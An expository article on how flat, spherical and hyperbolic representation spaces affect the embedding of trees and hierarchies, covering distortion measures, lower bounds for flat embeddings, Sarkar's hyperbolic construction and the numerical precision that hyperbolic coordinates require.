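# How the geometry of a representation space affects learning: flat, spherical, hyperbolic and graph-structured embeddings

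## What does it mean for a representation to have a geometry?

In machine learning, an embedding assigns each data item, such as a word, an image or a node of a network, a point in some space. That space, together with its rule for measuring distance, is the representation space. Its geometry limits which distances between the points are possible. Most models use flat space, the ordinary space of school geometry extended to many dimensions. Especially since 2017, researchers have also trained models whose points lie in curved spaces and built networks that compute along the links of a graph. They hope that a space whose geometry matches the data will represent the data's relations more accurately, and perhaps let a model learn them from fewer examples.

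### Four entries of a taxonomy

A small taxonomy has *mammal* at the top and *dog*, *cat* and *horse* directly below it. The distance between two entries is the number of links on the path that joins them. Each animal is at distance 1 from *mammal* and 2 from each of the other animals, since the path from *dog* to *cat* goes up to *mammal* and down again. A simple embedding in the plane puts *mammal* at (0, 0), *dog* at (1, 0), *cat* at (−0.5, 0.87) and *horse* at (−0.5, −0.87).

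The individual coordinates have no meaning. If we rotate the whole picture by 40 degrees, every animal's numbers change, but a program that looks for the point nearest to *dog* still finds *mammal*, because it depends only on relations between points. *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (Nickel and Kiela, 2017) notes that embedding methods usually measure similarity by a distance or an inner product. The inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results, which combines the lengths of two vectors with the angle between them. A neural network layer also uses inner products. It multiplies the embedding by a matrix of weights, and each output is the inner product of the embedding with one row of that matrix.

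Even a classifier can be described in terms of distances. The usual final layer, the softmax, computes a score ⟨a, x⟩ − b for each class from the embedding x and turns the scores into probabilities. *Hyperbolic Neural Networks* (Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann, 2018) rewrites that score as the length of a times the signed distance from x to the boundary where the score is zero. Only this second form carries over to a curved space, which has distances but no ordinary vector addition.

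Anyone who stores data as vectors and compares them in the standard way has therefore already chosen flat geometry. *Into the Wild*, a blog post from the research group Stanford DAWN, argues that this choice is not neutral. In the example, *dog* and *cat* lie 1.73 apart in the plane, but the taxonomy requires 2. Adding flat dimensions cannot fully fix this. If *dog* and *cat* each lie 1 from *mammal* and 2 from each other, *mammal* must be the midpoint between them. The same holds for *dog* and *horse*, so *horse* would have to be at the same point as *cat*.

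### Curvature and the three uniform spaces

A metric space is a set of points with a distance between every pair. The distance is zero only between a point and itself, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. The taxonomy with its path lengths is a metric space of four points. The plane is also a metric space, and so is the surface of the Earth, with distance measured along the ground.

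Curvature measures how far distances in a space depart from those of flat geometry. The curvature of a surface can be measured without leaving it. The points at distance r from a fixed point, measured along the surface, form a circle with circumference C(r). On flat ground C(r) is 2πr, on a dome it is smaller, and on a saddle it is larger. The curvature at the point is the limit of 3(2πr − C(r)) / (πr³) as r shrinks to zero, a formula that Bertrand, Diguet and Puiseux published in 1848.

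Curvature can also be found from angles. *RiemannGL* (Sun, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of curved geometry in graph learning, starts its account of curvature from the Gauss–Bonnet theorem. By this theorem, the angles of a triangle add up to π plus the total curvature inside it. On a globe of radius 1, a triangle with one corner at the pole and two on the equator, a quarter turn apart, has three right angles. Their sum exceeds π by π/2, which is the triangle's area.

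In more than two dimensions a space has a curvature for every two-dimensional slice through every point. Things simplify if the space looks the same in all directions. Chamberlain, Clough and Deisenroth (2017), in *Neural Embeddings of Graphs in Hyperbolic Space*, list only three such types, which the sign of the curvature tells apart:

- Flat (Euclidean) space has curvature zero.
- Spherical space has constant positive curvature. It is the surface of a sphere that sits in a flat space with one more dimension. On a sphere of radius 1, the distance between two points is the angle between them, arccos⟨x, y⟩.
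- Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature and resembles a saddle at every point.

A circle of radius r has circumference 2πr on a surface of curvature 0, 2π sin r at curvature +1, and 2π sinh r at curvature −1. Since sinh r = (eʳ − e⁻ʳ)/2, it soon grows like eʳ/2.

| Radius r | Flat, 2πr | Spherical, 2π sin r | Hyperbolic, 2π sinh r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.28 | 5.29 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 12.57 | 5.71 | 22.79 |
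| 10 | 62.83 | no such circle | 69,198 |

On the unit sphere, the farthest point from the start is the one opposite it, at r = π, about 3.14. Circles centred on the start grow until they reach the equator, at r = π/2, and then shrink. The circumference formula gives −3.42 at r = 10, but this value is meaningless because no point on the sphere is that far away.

Curvature also affects how area grows with radius. A disc of radius 10 has an area of 314 in the flat plane and about 69,192 in the hyperbolic plane, while the whole unit sphere has an area of only 12.57. The outermost band of width 1 holds 63% of the hyperbolic disc's area, compared with 19% for the flat disc. In d dimensions, the volume of a flat ball grows as r to the power d, and that of a hyperbolic ball grows roughly as e to the power (d − 1)r. The number of nodes in a tree where every node has two children also grows exponentially,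 doubling at each level. This shared exponential growth is the main reason for using hyperbolic space to represent trees.

A small hyperbolic circle is almost the same length as a flat circle of the same radius, and at curvature −1 and r = 0.1 it is only 0.17% longer. For curvature −κ, the relative difference depends only on √κ·r, so a stronger curvature has the same effect as a shorter unit of length. Alvarado (2026) notes in *What Survives Composition?*, a survey of hyperbolic neural networks, that a network that keeps all its points at small √κ·r uses an almost flat region, whatever the value of κ.

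### Coordinates for hyperbolic space

A computer needs coordinates for hyperbolic points, and the most familiar system is the Poincaré ball. Its points are the vectors of length less than 1, and at curvature −1 the distance between u and v is

d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) ),

where ‖u‖ is the ordinary length of u and arcosh is the inverse of cosh r = (eʳ + e⁻ʳ)/2. The denominator approaches zero as either point nears the rim, so a small step in coordinates covers a great distance there. Points at coordinate radius 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 lie at hyperbolic distances 1.10, 2.94, 5.29 and 7.60 from the centre. Each further nine adds about 2.3, and the rim itself is infinitely far away. The shortest path between two points off a common diameter is an arc that bends towards the centre, because the same coordinate step costs less distance there. Angles, unlike lengths,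 come out the same as in flat space.

The Lorentz model describes the same space with one extra coordinate, x₀. Its points satisfy −x₀² + x₁² + … + x_d² = −1 and x₀ > 0, so they form one sheet of a hyperboloid. The distance between two points is arcosh(−⟨x, y⟩), where ⟨x, y⟩ is the dot product with a minus sign on the x₀ term. Dropping x₀ and dividing the remaining coordinates by x₀ + 1 maps the points to the Poincaré ball and preserves all distances. Nickel and Kiela (2018), in *Learning Continuous Hierarchies in the Lorentz Model of Hyperbolic Geometry*, trained in Lorentz coordinates, which avoid the unstable fraction in the Poincaré formula, and drew the results in the Poincaré disc. Alvarado works through five such coordinate systems. The choice among them affects numerical accuracy and convenience, but not the geometry.

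Most network layers produce flat vectors of any length, and many of those would fall outside the ball. The exponential map carries them in. At any point of a curved space there is a flat space of directions and speeds, the tangent space. The exponential map takes a vector v from it, sets off from the point in the direction of v, and travels for one unit of time along the straightest path at a speed equal to the length of v. From the centre of the Poincaré ball, Ganea and colleagues give it as

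exp₀(v) = tanh(‖v‖) · v / ‖v‖.

The exponential map at the centre of the Poincaré ball keeps a vector's direction and uses tanh to squeeze its length into the range from 0 to 1. A vector of length 3 maps to a point at coordinate radius 0.995. The hyperbolic distance from the centre to that point is 6, because the standard convention doubles lengths at the centre. The logarithmic map is the inverse.

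The map preserves angles at the centre and, up to that factor of 2, distances from the centre, but it changes distances between points that lie in different directions. For example, two vectors of length 3 at a right angle both land at distance 6 from the centre. The resulting points are 11.3 apart in hyperbolic space, compared with 8.5 in flat space, which is close to the length of 12 for a path through the centre. Similarly, the path between two siblings in a taxonomy goes through their parent.

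### How to measure the fit

Let d be the true distance between two items and e the distance between their embeddings. *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018) defines three measures of fidelity that recur in the literature.

**Worst-case distortion** is the largest value of e/d over all pairs, divided by the smallest. A perfect embedding scores 1, and multiplying every embedded distance by the same factor doesn't change the score. In the flat picture of the four entries, e/d is 1 for each animal and *mammal* and 0.866 for each pair of animals, so the worst-case distortion is 1.155, however large the picture is. In the hyperbolic plane, the distortion does depend on size. With links of length 5 and the same angles, two animals are 9.71 apart instead of the ideal 10, and the distortion falls to 1.03. Longer links bring it as close to 1 as one likes,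 but never exactly to 1, because the midpoint argument above also holds in hyperbolic space.

**Average distortion** is the mean of |e − d|/d over all pairs, so 0 means every distance is exact. The flat picture scores 0.067 because three pairs are exact and three are 13.4% too short. This measure does depend on scale, so *Tree! I am no Tree! I am a Low Dimensional Hyperbolic Embedding* (2020) fits one common scale factor before computing it. Sun and colleagues divide by e, whereas De Sa and colleagues divide by d, so average distortions from different papers are not always comparable.

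**Mean average precision (MAP)** measures how highly an item's true neighbours rank by closeness to it, regardless of the size of the distances. For each true neighbour of an item, MAP takes all the points at least as close to the item as that neighbour and computes the fraction that are true neighbours. It averages these fractions over the item's neighbours, then over all items. The flat picture scores a perfect 1 despite its wrong distances. If *dog* and *cat* were so close together that each was the other's nearest point, each would score 1/2 and the MAP would drop to 0.75.

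MAP is a local measure because it checks only whether each item's immediate neighbours come first. Average and worst-case distortion are global because they use every pair, but the average can be low even when some pairs are badly distorted. In *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space*, van Spengler and Mettes (2025) compared methods on an evolutionary tree of mosses. An older method, h-MDS, which derives coordinates from the table of distances, had an average distortion of 0.04, against 0.40 for their own method at the same numerical precision. But h-MDS collapses whole subtrees to single points, which puts distinct species at distance zero and makes its worst-case distortion infinite, compared with 9.42 for their method.

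Sample size can also mislead. In a random-projection experiment in *RAP* (2026), mean distortion fell as the number of points rose, even though the method's guarantee had not improved. The distortion of the worst pair, however, can only stay the same or rise as points are added to a set.

### Two sources of error

A faithful embedding does not guarantee good predictions, because a model also has to find the right embedding from limited data. Generalisation error is the gap between a model's performance on its training data and its performance on new data from the same source. How a model handles new data depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions that favour some solutions over others before it sees any data. The choice of representation space is one such assumption. Nickel and Kiela chose hyperbolic space in 2017 partly for this reason, arguing that a bias suited to hierarchies should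 allow smaller embeddings that generalise better.

Let R(f) be the average error of a predictor f on new data. Let R* be the lowest error that any predictor could reach, f° the best predictor the model can express in its space, and f̂ the one it actually learns. Then

R(f̂) − R* = [R(f°) − R*] + [R(f̂) − R(f°)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, which arises when the space cannot hold the pattern, however much data there is. A model that must place the four entries on a line has this problem, because a line has room for one animal on each side of *mammal* and none for a third. The second bracket is the estimation error, which arises when the space can hold the pattern but there are too few data to single it out. A model with a thousand flat dimensions and no information about *horse* could put *horse* almost anywhere without contradicting its data.

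Generalisation error limits the second bracket, the estimation error. Suppose training error and true error differ by at most ε for every predictor the model can express, and f̂ has the lowest training error of them all. Then the true error of f̂ is at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is no higher than the training error of f°, which is at most R(f°) + ε. So the estimation error is at most 2ε. In practice an optimiser may fail to find the predictor with the lowest training error, which adds to the second bracket.

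Geometry affects both approximation error and the risk of overfitting. In flat space, the usual way to reduce approximation error is to add dimensions, but each one adds a parameter for every item, and Nickel and Kiela warn that this can lead to overfitting as well as more computation. A space that matches the data may need fewer dimensions, while a poor match causes approximation error that more data can't remove.

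They tested for the two errors with separate tasks on WordNet, a large database of English words and their relations. In the reconstruction task, the model trained on every link of the noun hierarchy and then had to recover them from distances alone. In the link-prediction task, it had to recover links withheld from training. Poor reconstruction points to approximation error, or to an optimiser that missed a good placement. Good reconstruction with poor prediction of the withheld links points to estimation error.

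## Why can flat space not hold a large tree faithfully?

The four-entry taxonomy has no exact copy in flat space, but the midpoint argument leaves open how large the error must be. Place the root at the origin and k children at distance 1 from it, so that the children are unit vectors v₁, …, v_k. The squared distances between children, added up over all pairs, come to

k² − ‖v₁ + … + v_k‖²,

which is at most k². There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the two closest children are at most √(2k/(k − 1)) apart. For three children the limit is √3, so the flat picture of the taxonomy, with 1.73 in place of 2, already spreads them as far as possible.

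The limit holds in any number of dimensions. Placing the children at unequal distances from the root doesn't help, because by the same sum the closest two are at most √3 times as far apart as the farthest child is from the root. The picture's worst-case distortion of 2/√3 is therefore the lowest possible in flat space. *Constant Curvature Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) also contains this value, and Linial, in *Finite Metric Spaces*, names the same planar arrangement, with angles of 120 degrees, as the least distorted.

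With more children the limit falls, to 1.63 for four and 1.49 for ten, and it approaches √2. The worst-case distortion of a star, which is a root with many children and nothing else, therefore rises towards √2 but never passes it, as long as the space has the k − 1 dimensions needed to spread k children evenly. When a space has far fewer dimensions than that, crowding becomes the main problem.

### A million leaves in a ball

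Suppose N points lie in a ball of radius 1 in k flat dimensions, and the closest two are δ apart. Draw a small ball of radius δ/2 around each point. The small balls do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + δ/2. Volume in k dimensions grows as the k-th power of the radius, so

N (δ/2)ᵏ ≤ (1 + δ/2)ᵏ.

Taking k-th roots and solving for δ gives δ ≤ 2/(N^(1/k) − 1). For a million leaves, the bound depends on the dimension as follows.

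| Dimensions k | N^(1/k) | Closest pair is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 3.98 | 0.67 |
| 768 | 1.018 | 110 |

The last row carries no information, because no two points in a ball of radius 1 can be more than 2 apart. The bound drops below 2 only when N exceeds 2ᵏ. For a million points, that means at most 19 dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the vector size of the smaller version of Google's language model BERT, it would take more than 10²³¹ points. A million points need not be crowded in 768 dimensions. If they are placed at random on the surface of the ball, their directions are all nearly perpendicular to one another, and the closest two points are typically about 1.2 apart.

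Let h be the depth of a tree with N leaves embedded in k-dimensional flat space, and let M be the largest factor by which the embedding stretches any distance. All the leaves then lie within hM of the root, so at least two of them lie within 2hM/(N^(1/k) − 1) of each other. Their distance in the tree is at least 2, so the worst-case distortion is at least (N^(1/k) − 1)/h. A star with a million leaves has h = 1, so its distortion is at least 999 in the plane and 2.98 in ten dimensions. A binary tree of depth 20, which has 1,048,576 leaves, has a distortion of at least 51 in the plane.

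The two leaves that collide might be siblings, and confusing siblings may be harmless. Rawal and Vishwanath (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning*, rule out this case by picking one leaf from each subtree that starts at half the depth. In a binary tree of depth 40 there are about a million such subtrees, and any two of the chosen leaves are at least 42 links apart. The packing bound still applies, so in the plane two of these distant leaves lie within 0.002 times the ball's radius of each other. To tell them apart, a predictor must change its output very steeply, and Rawal and Vishwanath base their sample complexity result on this.

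### Few dimensions: distortion grows as a power of the tree's size

The packing argument gives a lower bound on distortion. In *Embedding tree metrics into low-dimensional Euclidean spaces*, Gupta (2000) showed how to embed any tree with L leaves and links of any length in d dimensions with distortion of order L^(1/(d−1)), up to logarithmic factors. For stars, the best possible distortion is of order L^(1/d), which matches the packing bound.

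In the plane, Gupta's upper bound on distortion grows as n, while the lower bound from stars grows as √n. Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues (2003), in *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees*, closed this gap for trees whose links all have length 1, showing that every such tree with n nodes fits in the plane with distortion of order √n. They put the root at the tip of an angle that opens upwards, place each level of the tree on its own horizontal line, and divide the angle among the subtrees in proportion to their numbers of nodes. Nodes on one level can still crowd together, so a last step raises each node by between 0 and √n, according to its place in the left-to-right order. Two nodes then differ in height if few others lie between them, and in horizontal position if many do.

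Distortion depends on a tree's shape as well as its size. Babilon and colleagues studied fans, in which several paths of equal length meet at the root. A fan of 100 paths with 1,000 links each needs a distortion of order 100 in the plane, so no bound based only on the number of leaves can improve on Gupta's exponent. For a fan of √n paths of length √n, straight rays give a distortion of order √n. By packing the ends of the paths into discs, they reduced this to order n^(5/12), and they proved that no arrangement has a lower order.

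Taxonomies resemble balanced trees, and *When Curvature Beats Dimension* (Rauniyar, 2025) proves that a balanced tree of height h in which every node has b children needs distortion of order (b^(h/2))^(1/d) in d flat dimensions. With b = 2 and h = 20, this is 32 for d = 2, 2 for d = 10 and 1.01 for d = 768. These values omit constant factors, so they show the trend, not the actual distortion. Rauniyar proposes such formulas as a design rule for computing how many flat dimensions a tree needs, given its branching factor, its height and the tolerable distortion.

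### Many dimensions: distortion hardly grows at all

Bourgain (1986), in *The Metrical Interpretation of Superreflexivity in Banach Spaces*, proved that embedding a complete binary tree of depth h in flat space causes worst-case distortion of order at least √(log h), however many dimensions the space has. Such a tree with n nodes has a depth of about log₂ n, so the bound is of order √(log log n).

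Linial and Saks (2003), in *The Euclidean Distortion of Complete Binary Trees*, gave a short proof that shows where the error comes from. Let v be a node m links below u, and let w and w′ be nodes m links below v on different branches. In the tree, v is the midpoint between u and w, and also between u and w′. If flat space kept both midpoints exactly, w and w′ would be the same point, as *cat* and *horse* would be in the small taxonomy. An embedding can keep w and w′ apart only by bending the paths at v.

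Bending uses up length, and the parallelogram law measures how much. For any three points a, b and c,

‖a − 2b + c‖² + ‖a − c‖² = 2‖a − b‖² + 2‖b − c‖².

Let a, b and c be the images of the start, middle and end of a path of 2m links, and let the stretch of a path be the embedded distance between its ends divided by its length in links. Then the squared bend, ‖a − 2b + c‖²/(2m)², equals the average squared stretch of the two halves minus the squared stretch of the whole. If no link is longer than 1 in the embedding, the average squared stretch is at most 1 for single links and cannot fall below 0 for longer paths, so the average squared bends at all scales add up to at most 1. A path of h links has about log₂ h scales, each twice as long as the one before, so at some scale the average squared bend is at most about 1/log₂ h. Averaging over all paths from the root to the leaves then gives two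 nodes w and w′ that are 2m apart in the tree but only of order 2m/√(log h) apart in the embedding.

The distortion grows very slowly with depth. Going from depth 20 to depth 40 multiplies the number of leaves by about a million but raises √(log h) by only 11%. Other trees are not much worse. Matoušek proved in 1999 that every tree with n nodes embeds in flat space with distortion of order at most √(log log n).

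Bourgain also wrote down an embedding that reaches the bound. It gives each node its own axis. A node has coordinate 1 on that axis, √2 on its parent's, √3 on its grandparent's and so on up to the root. Two nodes on the same level whose paths separate m levels above them are √(m(m + 1)) apart, which is between 0.5 and 0.71 of their path length 2m. Pairs on different levels also keep at least half their path length. Links get longer with depth, but slowly, and the longest at depth 20 measures 1.33. The worst-case distortion for the tree with a million leaves is therefore below 2.7, compared with at least 51 in the plane.

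That embedding uses about two million axes, one per node, but a good approximation needs far fewer. *The Geometry of Graphs and Some of Its Algorithmic Applications* (Linial, London and Rabinovich, 1995) reduces the number with a theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss, which guarantees that a projection onto random directions can map n points into a number of dimensions proportional to log n with only small changes in distance. In one standard form, 4 ln n/(ε²/2 − ε³/3) dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance within a factor of 1 − ε to 1 + ε. For the 2,097,151 nodes of the depth-20 tree and ε = 1/2, that is 699 dimensions, and the projection multiplies the distortion by at most √3. The whole tree can therefore be embedded in 768 flat dimensions with a worst-case distortion below 5, though this doesn't show that training would find such an embedding.

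The power law for few dimensions agrees with this result. With d = log₂ n dimensions, the factor n^(1/d) is exactly 2, so the crowding largely disappears once the number of dimensions grows as fast as the logarithm of the tree's size.

Tasks that need only the right neighbours, not the right distances, can use slightly fewer dimensions still. *A universal threshold for geometric embeddings of trees* (2025) studies embeddings in which two nodes lie within a fixed distance of each other exactly when they are linked. For trees whose nodes have a bounded number of links, about log N / log log N dimensions are enough, and complete binary trees need that many, up to a constant factor.

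### A bound that belongs to other graphs

Several machine-learning papers state a much larger lower bound on the distortion of trees in flat space than the correct one. Weber, Zaheer and colleagues (2020), in *Robust large-margin learning in hyperbolic space*, write that any flat embedding of a tree with N nodes has distortion of order at least log N, crediting Linial and colleagues. *GeoDM* (2025), a method for compressing training sets, relies on the same claim in a proof that flat distortion grows at least linearly with the radius R of the hyperbolic region filled by the data. The number of nodes in a tree inside such a region is exponential in R, so the correct bound gives growth like √(log R) instead.

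The log n bound in the 1995 paper is about expanders, which are graphs where every set of up to half the nodes has many links to the rest, even though each node has only a few links. A tree is the opposite, since cutting a single link splits it in two. Most pairs of nodes in an expander are of order log n links apart. But if an expander is placed in flat space with no link longer than 1, the average squared distance between nodes stays below a constant, however large the graph is, so long distances must shrink by a factor of order log n. Expanders are the worst case up to a constant factor, because Bourgain showed in 1985 that every metric on n points embeds in flat space with distortion at most of order log n.

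The log n that Linial and colleagues give for trees is a number of dimensions. They show that every tree embeds without distortion in a space of order log n dimensions, if length can be measured in a suitable non-Euclidean way. That may be how the two results came to be mixed up. Recent mathematical work gives the tree bound correctly. For example, *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics* (2026) uses √(log log n) for binary trees. The table compares the rates, with constant factors omitted from the last column. Planar graphs are graphs that can be drawn on paper without crossing links.

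| Metric on n points | Flat dimensions | Worst-case distortion grows like | Value at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees with links of length 1 | 2 | √n | 1,000 |
| Trees | unlimited | √(log log n) | 1.6 |
| Planar graphs | unlimited | √(log n) | 3.7 |
| Expanders | unlimited | log n | 13.8 |

According to the theorems, nearly all the difficulty of fitting large trees into flat space is in low dimensions. A reader who accepts the mistaken log n figure would conclude instead that flat models of any width fail on large trees.

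### Squared distance stores any tree exactly

All of these bounds assume that the straight-line distance between two points should match the path length between two nodes. The squared distance, however, can match the path length exactly. For example, adding *poodle* below *dog* in the taxonomy gives a tree of five nodes and four links. Each link gets its own coordinate, and each node has a 1 for every link on its path from the root and a 0 for every other link.

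| Node | *mammal–dog* | *mammal–cat* | *mammal–horse* | *dog–poodle* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mammal* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *dog* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *cat* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *horse* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *poodle* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The squared distance between two rows is the number of coordinates in which they differ. The four linked pairs differ in one coordinate. Four pairs differ in two: *mammal* and *poodle*, *dog* and *cat*, *dog* and *horse*, and *cat* and *horse*. *Poodle* differs from *cat* and from *horse* in three. All ten squared distances equal the path lengths in the tree.

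The same proof works for any tree. The coordinates of two nodes differ exactly on the links that belong to one node's root path and not the other's, and those links make up the path between the nodes. Each link adds 1 to the squared distance, so the squared distance equals the path length. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) calls this a Pythagorean embedding and gives the proof to explain why squared distances inside a language model had turned out to track the grammatical trees of sentences. If the links have different lengths, a step of √w along the axis of each link of length w keeps the squared distance equal to the path length. *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (2016) applies this version to evolutionary trees.

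If Euclidean distance raised to the power p must equal path length, 2 is the smallest p that works for every tree. In a star with edges of length 1, the children lie at distance 1 from the center and must be 2^(1/p) apart. But any k unit vectors include two that are at most √(2k/(k − 1)) apart, and this bound falls toward √2 as k grows. For p = 1.5, the children must be 1.59 apart, which is possible for four children but not for five. For any p below 2, the required distance is greater than √2, so a large enough star cannot be embedded.

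The same five points thus fit the tree perfectly or badly, depending on the distance measure. The straight-line distance between two nodes at path length m is √m. In the tree of depth 20, whose longest paths have 40 links, the worst-case distortion of this embedding would be √40, or 6.3, more than twice that of Bourgain's embedding. With squared distance, the distortion is 1. It is also 1 with city-block distance, the sum of the absolute differences of the coordinates, because every difference is 0 or 1 and squaring leaves it unchanged. The inner product of two nodes counts the links that their root paths share, which is the depth of their lowest common ancestor. All three distances rank neighbours perfectly, since squaring does not change which of two distances is larger. A model that only looks up nearest neighbours would therefore lose nothing in flat space, given enough dimensions.

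An exact embedding of this kind needs n − 1 dimensions for a tree with n nodes, or about two million for the tree with a million leaves. Coenen and colleagues note that any two such embeddings have the same shape, so no flat space with fewer dimensions can hold one. Sarkar's construction needs only two hyperbolic dimensions for a nearly exact copy. Coenen and colleagues also describe an approximation that uses fewer dimensions. It gives every link a random vector of length about 1 in d dimensions and places each node at the sum of the vectors on its root path. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem almost holds. For two nodes m links apart, the squared distance averages m, with a standard deviation of m√(2/d). (The paper gives a smaller value, but this one follows from the variance of a sum of squared Gaussian variables.) In 768 dimensions the standard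 deviation is about 5% of the path length, and the worst of the tree's two trillion pairs can be off by several times as much.

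## What does hyperbolic space gain, and what does it cost?

Flat space needs many dimensions to represent a large tree reasonably well, but the hyperbolic plane can represent any tree in two dimensions, with a worst-case distortion as close to 1 as one likes. The hyperbolic plane's shortest paths make this possible.

Take two points at distance r from the origin, in directions that differ by an angle θ. At curvature −1, their distance d satisfies

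sinh(d/2) = sinh(r) · sin(θ/2).

In flat space the same formula holds without the two sinh functions. When both points are far out, the hyperbolic formula is nearly

d ≈ 2r − 2 ln(1/sin(θ/2)).

The first term, 2r, is the length of the route through the origin. The second is how much shorter the direct path is, and it doesn't depend on r. It is 0.69 for a right angle and 9.5 for an angle of one degree. Two points separated by one degree are therefore 10.5 apart at r = 10, about half the length of the route through the origin, and 190.5 apart at r = 100, which is 95% of that length. In flat space, the direct path is 0.9% as long as the route through the origin at every radius.

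The direct path between the two points also runs close to the origin. If their directions form a right angle, the path passes within 0.88 of the origin, however far out the points lie. In flat space, the path between points at distance r from the origin would stay 0.71r away. In a tree, the path between two siblings runs exactly through their parent. Hyperbolic paths between distant points nearly do the same, and De Sa and colleagues identify this as the property that makes tree embeddings work.

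### Sarkar's construction

In 2011 Sarkar turned this property into an algorithm, which De Sa and colleagues describe for the Poincaré disc:

1. Choose a length τ for every link. Put the root at the origin and its children at equal angles on the circle of coordinate radius (e^τ − 1)/(e^τ + 1), which lies at hyperbolic distance τ.
2. Take a node whose children still have no place. Reflect the disc so that this node moves to the origin. The reflection changes coordinates but no hyperbolic distances.
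3. Place the children on the same circle around the origin. If the node has k links, divide the circle into k equal angles and leave one direction for the parent.
4. Reflect everything back. The node and its parent return to their old places, and each child now lies exactly τ from the node.
5. Repeat for the children.

In the small taxonomy with τ = 5, *mammal* is at the origin and *dog* is at coordinate radius 0.987. *Dog* has two links, so *poodle* goes directly across *dog* from *mammal*, at coordinate radius 0.9999 and hyperbolic distance 10 from the origin.

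The algorithm visits each node once and involves no training. If τ is large enough to keep the branches apart, each node's neighbours in the tree are also its nearest points, so the mean average precision (MAP) is 1. Longer distances come out slightly short, because a path saves a little length at every node where it turns. Since the saving hardly depends on τ, longer links make it matter less. De Sa and colleagues give a link length that guarantees a worst-case distortion of at most 1 + ε:

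τ = ((1 + ε)/ε) · 2 ln(2k/π),

where k is now the largest number of links at any node. In a binary tree a node has at most three, one to its parent and two to its children. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives 11 × 2 × 0.647, or about 14.2 per link.

This guarantee is loose. All the angles in the embedded binary tree are 120 degrees, so one can compute the distortion directly. Links of length 14.2 give a distortion of about 1.02, and links of length 3.4 are enough for 1.10. Rawal and Vishwanath get the same effect by fixing the link length and raising the curvature.

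### The price in bits

Near the rim of the Poincaré disc, a point at hyperbolic distance d from the centre has a coordinate radius of about 1 − 2e^(−d), and a computer needs about 1.44d binary digits to distinguish that radius from 1. Consider a binary tree of depth 20 with its root at the centre. If each link has length 14.2, the leaves are 285 from the root and need about 410 bits per coordinate. If each link has length 3.4, the leaves are 68 from the root and need about 98 bits. Standard 64-bit numbers have 53 significant binary digits, too few for either tree.

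Changing coordinates does not remove the need for high numerical precision in hyperbolic space, because a b-bit format can represent at most 2ᵇ points, and the number of points needed to cover a hyperbolic ball to a fixed accuracy grows exponentially with its radius. De Sa and colleagues conclude that representing a distance d takes on the order of d bits, compared with log d in flat space.

A tree whose longest path has ℓ links needs on the order of (ℓ/ε) log k bits. This grows in proportion to path length but only logarithmically with the number of children, k, so bushy trees need few bits and long chains need many. A star with a million leaves, which has a distortion of at least 999 in the flat plane, needs links of length about 139 in the hyperbolic plane to reach a distortion of 1.1, which takes roughly 200 bits. A fan of 100 paths with 1,000 links each needs links of length only 38,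 but its ends then lie 38,000 from the root, and storing them takes about 55,000 bits.

Extra dimensions help by allowing wider angles between paths. In 50 dimensions, the 100 paths of the fan can follow the positive and negative axes, so that any two are at least 90 degrees apart. The links can then shrink to 3.8 and the requirement to 5,500 bits. Adding more dimensions helps very little, because 100 directions can't all be much more than 90 degrees apart.

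De Sa and colleagues measured the trade-off between dimension and precision on WordNet's noun hierarchy. It has 74,374 entries and 75,834 links, 1,461 more than a tree of that size, so they first extracted a tree from it. Their two-dimensional embedding reached a mean average precision of 0.989, compared with 0.87 for Nickel and Kiela's 200-dimensional embeddings, but it needed almost 500 bits per coordinate. With ten dimensions, 32 bits were enough. The two-dimensional embedding therefore takes about 1,000 bits per entry and the ten-dimensional one 320, whereas a flat vector with 768 coordinates of 32 bits takes 24,576. Both hyperbolic embeddings need much less storage than the flat vector, but the two-dimensional one requires a precision that graphics processors don't support directly.

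In ten dimensions, the algorithm must spread a node's children evenly over a sphere instead of a circle. Van Spengler and Mettes solve this problem numerically by maximising the smallest angle between any two children. On a binary tree with a depth of 8 links, in ten dimensions and 32-bit arithmetic, this gave a worst-case distortion of 1.64, against 18.4 when they drew the directions from a precomputed set. They also store each coordinate as a sum of several 64-bit numbers, which graphics processors can handle. On their moss tree, whose longest path has 30 links, this raised the precision from 53 to 417 bits and cut the worst-case distortion from 9.42 to 1.06.

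### Where ordinary arithmetic gives out

The standard number formats used to train most models limit how far a point can lie from the origin. Mishne, Wan and colleagues (2022) worked out the limits for 64-bit numbers in *The Numerical Stability of Hyperbolic Representation Learning*. In the Poincaré ball, points beyond a distance of about 38 round onto the rim. In the Lorentz model, the limit is about 19. A point at distance d has a first Lorentz coordinate of cosh d, and its remaining coordinates have length sinh d. The relative difference between these two values shrinks like e^(−2d), while the gap to the rim of the ball shrinks like e^(−d). The Lorentz limit is less strict, however, because the remaining coordinates stay usable after the difference has vanished.

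Lower precision brings the limits closer. *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (2026) gives the distance at which the two Lorentz quantities round to the same number in four formats. In the ball, a point reaches the rim at a distance of about (p + 1) ln 2, where p is the number of significant binary digits. The last column shows how many levels of a binary tree fit within each limit when each link has length 3.4, which gives a distortion of 1.10.

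| Format | Significant digits p | Limit, Poincaré | Limit, Lorentz | Tree levels, Poincaré / Lorentz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 53 | 37.4 | 18.7 | 11 / 5 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 17.3 | 8.4 | 5 / 2 |
| 16-bit (half precision) | 11 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2 / 1 |
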